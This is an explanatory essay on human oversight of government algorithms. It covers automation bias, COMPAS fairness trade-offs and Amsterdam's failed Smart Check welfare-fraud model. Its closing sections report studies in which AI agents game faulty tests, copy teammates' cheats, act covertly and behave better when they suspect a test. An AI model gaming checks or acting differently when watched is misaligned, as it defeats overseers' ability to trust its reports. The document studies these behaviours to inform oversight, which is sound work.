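Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. In an early experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, and some of them had a computer that announced events they needed to respond to. When the computer failed to announce an event, those students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had the same instruments but no computer.

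The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act expects too much of providers, because the bias also depends on how the deployer organises the work. A caseworker who knows about the bias, for example, may still have only four minutes for each file. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that regulators can easily enforce a duty to make people aware of something.

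*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three kinds of human oversight. People can approve each decision, watch a running system and step in when something looks wrong, or set the system's goals and check its overall results. Approving each decision gives people the most control, but it is slow, and under a heavy caseload reviewers end up approving decisions without properly checking them.

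### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies on how officials should oversee algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of these policies rely on people to judge an algorithm's advice well, which most people cannot do. In experiments, people often accept bad advice, reject good advice and misjudge how accurate an algorithm is.

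Green ran one of those experiments with Yiling Chen in 2019. They showed people descriptions of criminal defendants, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and asked them to predict what the defendants would do. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. Seeing the score also led them to rate Black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky. The participants were online workers, so judges might behave differently.

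Green also thinks that oversight policies can do harm, because they let an agency defend a doubtful algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, then blame the official when something goes wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), warns agencies not to use a human reviewer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Checking cases one at a time can also miss a mistake in the rule itself. For example, an official who checked the division in a Robodebt calculation would have found it correct.

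Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before adopting it, by showing that it suits the decision and producing evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. An agency could adopt the algorithm only if a democratic public review approved. Existing systems could face the same test when their contracts come up for renewal. This standard is demanding because few agencies have measured whether their reviewers catch mistakes. They could do so cheaply by adding known errors to the caseload.

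### Reviewers who cannot tell good advice from bad

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received advice from a system programmed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in about 55% of cases, whichever system gave it. The fair system reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

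These professionals rejected almost half of the advice, but they rejected fair and unfair advice equally often. Human review helps only if reviewers are much more likely to overturn a wrong recommendation than a right one.

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who overturns half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones removes 50 mistakes and adds 45, which leaves 95. If the reviewer overturns 10% of the right ones instead, the total rises to 140, which is worse than no review. To reduce mistakes when 10% of recommendations are wrong, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong one as a right one. If the software improves until only 1% are wrong, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely.

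This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. An agency that most wants to avoid wrongful accusations can let reviewers clear people but not accuse them. Reviewers may then let some fraud through, but they cannot increase the number of people wrongly accused.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of relevant facts the algorithm did not have.

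### When review helps

A randomised trial in Colorado had a much better result. In one of the state's largest counties, teams of about five child protection workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children over 17 months. For a random selection of families, but not for the others, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years. Workers did not have to consult the score, but they did so in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

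The researchers then checked hospital records from across the state. Children whose scores were available to the teams had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell, but the drop was barely statistically significant. Differences in harm between disadvantaged children and others appeared to halve, but this result was not statistically significant.

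The workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. The model summarised a family's history with the agency but could not take into account the new allegation, which the workers could read. Notes from their meetings suggest that having the score let them concentrate on what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the score alone would have. They could not test this directly because the law did not allow a comparison group in which the algorithm decided by itself.

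The Colorado trial complicates the case against making predictions about individuals. The model predicts removal from the home, the target that Wang and her co-authors criticised in Allegheny County, yet using it seems to have protected children. But the score only informed a discussion among people who had other evidence. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for adding a score to a working human process than for adding a person to an automated one.

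Some evidence from Allegheny County suggests that people can notice when such software goes wrong. A technical fault there caused the system to display some incorrect scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that call workers were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, even when ignoring a score required a supervisor's approval. The workers could look up much of a family's history themselves.

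Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. A benefit officer reviewing a fraud flag may catch a mistake if they can phone the employer, but can add little if they see only the flag and the two earnings figures behind it.

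### Why a score cannot be fair by every measure

If reviewers pass on a system's bias, it makes sense to remove the bias from the system, but people first have to agree on what counts as bias. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, an American tool for estimating the risk of reoffending.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. Its analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compares the scores of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

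Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given rating meant much the same for Black and white defendants. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. ProPublica accepted that the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, but maintained that the errors did more harm to Black defendants.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides' figures could be right. Suppose a share p of a group will reoffend, which is known as the base rate. The tool misses a share FNR of these people (the false-negative rate), so it correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group. If a share PPV of all its flags are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of the group who will not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false-positive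 rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The table applies this to two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates. In both groups the tool misses 30% of the people who will reoffend, and 70% of its flags are correct.

| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
| All flags | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 90 |
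| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 13% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher reoffending rate. No adjustment can make all three measures equal across the groups while their reoffending rates differ, unless the tool predicts perfectly.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags had been equally reliable, the formula would still give a false-positive rate of about 27% for white defendants, compared with 45% for Black defendants. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for most of the gap ProPublica found.

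These base rates, however, count arrests rather than crimes, so they exaggerate the difference between the groups if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a separate error in how ProPublica selected cases, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. Correcting it makes the flags look less reliable but barely changes the false-positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

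The conflict is less severe if people can accept approximate fairness. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) showed that many models can come close to equality on all three measures even when base rates differ moderately. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that base rates can change, because people respond to the consequences of a flag. A government could adjust those consequences until the two groups behaved alike. But if that meant penalizing one group more harshly than the other for the same flag, it would replace one inequality with another.

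### How Amsterdam tried to build a fair fraud model

Amsterdam had to choose between such measures when it built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people, find more real errors and save €2.4 million a year. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) recounts the project, drawing on an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw*.

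The city took almost every precaution experts recommend. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a learned model that shows how much each fact adds to a person's score. The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. Officials assessed its effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted the firm Deloitte. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes a plan for one employee to check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another to investigate it, and a third to make the decision. Staff received training and instructions to guard against automation bias.

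As value sensitive design recommends, officials consulted the people the model would score. The Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded officials to remove age and several other variables, then asked them to abandon the project. The city went ahead even though the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

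Developers had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could have learned the investigators' prejudices. They tested it on nearly a year of recent applications, and staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

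| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Most of these measures show bias against foreigners, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

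The developers then reweighted the training data. Suppose past investigators had found problems in 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western ones. If each non-Western case with a problem counts as 0.83 of a case and each one without a problem counts as 1.25, the two kinds balance at 50 each. Reversing the weights balances the Western cases too, and the retrained model is less likely to treat facts associated with nationality as signs of a problem. In Amsterdam this almost eliminated the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction increased the bias against parents, which the city had not checked for.

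In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. Its bias had also reversed, so it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced them entirely. If so, the city could compare the model only with the caseworkers' earlier work.

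In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The threshold was probably one cause of the failure. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants in ordinary work. The model flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. If that score means a 56% chance of a problem in a group where half of the cases have one, the same evidence means only about a 9% chance in a group where 7% do. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have removed the new bias.

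Chance may explain part of the reversal. If the model wrongly flagged 98 of 800 female applicants and 80 of 800 male applicants, it would have wrongly flagged women about 22% more often. A gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model treated women and men alike. A larger pilot could have settled the question, but it would have put more people through needless investigations.

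Smart Check failed on the one fairness measure the city had chosen. The mathematical conflict between fairness measures does not explain this failure, because it only prevents a model from satisfying every measure at once. The correction worked on old applications but not on new ones, which is a reason for caution about other repairs that developers have tested only on stored records, including the one that reduced racial disparity in the American health-care model.

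### What people concluded from Smart Check

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to test and improve the model. The data scientist Loek Berkers pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, since the city's own analysis had found them biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

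Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought more testing would not address the real problem. Before the pilot, he had warned that equalising results for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women, or those in certain neighbourhoods, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to find. He also considered it illegitimate to judge people by predictions of their behaviour. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

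Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, thought officials had followed many procedures without settling the political question of when profiling is justified. A colleague had suggested to her that the money could have paid for more staff to meet people in person. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* traces these differences to a deeper disagreement about whether careful design can make such systems fair, or whether some uses are incompatible with human rights however well they are designed.

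Berkers and Chen are right that cancelling the model did nothing about the caseworkers' bias. But that bias is also a reason to retrain caseworkers or check their decisions, which the city could do without another model. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, then postponed it several times. According to the Algorithm Register, a Dutch municipality looked into an improved risk model for re-examining benefit recipients and concluded that it could not currently develop one that fitted its policy. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that nobody can completely prevent algorithms from discriminating, and that it might be better to concentrate on preventing fraud.

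Institutions with older systems may learn most from how easily Amsterdam stopped using its model. The city had tested the model on a limited number of people, had measured how its caseworkers performed, and still employed those caseworkers. An agency that has used a fraud model for ten years may have no recent record of how its staff would do without it. It could start building one by having caseworkers assess a random sample of claims without seeing the model's flags.

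### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Redesigning an AI agent usually means training it to follow rules and then testing whether it does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that an agent can pass such a test when it works alone and fail when it works with others. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

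Vaid gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them not to trick the test and to report any task they could not complete. Across 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, Vaid varied what they could see of one another's work. Most agents used the same OpenAI model, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone.

In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single sentence in the instructions could also start the cheating. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when told that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests.

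Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway. When an automatic check had accepted a cheat, a later note that an audit had reversed the decision cut copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came early, when nothing in the record marked the cheat as accepted. After such a warning, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the record marked the cheat as accepted.

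In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. An agency that uses agents might therefore reduce repeat cheating by starting a new session for each case and removing rejected work from shared files, though Vaid did not test whether removing rejected work would help.

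The choice of model also mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another recent study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a buyer cannot assume that one company's agents are always safer.

Every task in these experiments was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the experiments cannot show how often agents in a benefit office would begin to cheat. But if an agency marks a claim as successfully processed whenever an agent closes it within a day, one agent may close claims without reading the evidence, and other agents may find its work in the shared record.

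### From tests to real use

An agent may also behave better in a test because it recognises the test. Bronson Schoen, Evgenia Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as lying about their work or hiding relevant information. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions by one of the models, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

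This large improvement carried over to unfamiliar situations. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary work. The models are more than a year old, but newer ones are unlikely to be worse at recognising a test.

Neither Vaid nor Schoen and colleagues studied agents working for a public agency, so their results do not show how many claims such agents would wrongly refuse or whether officials would notice. An agency could learn more by having an agent propose decisions on real claims, without carrying them out, and comparing those decisions with the ones experienced staff make. Amsterdam did something similar before its pilot and still ran into an unexpected problem, so the agency would have to keep checking random cases after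 it let the agent act.

The agency could not check everything an agent does. Existing forms of human oversight assume that a system gives a person a result to consider, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes, but an agent may take dozens of steps on its own. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps on each of 1,000 claims a day. At one minute a step, reviewing them all would take about 667 hours, a full day's work for about 90 officials. That workload is a practical reason to share Breeden's doubt that a person can oversee everything an agent does. The agency could instead require an official's approval for the few steps that would do the most damage if they were wrong, such as stopping a household's payments.
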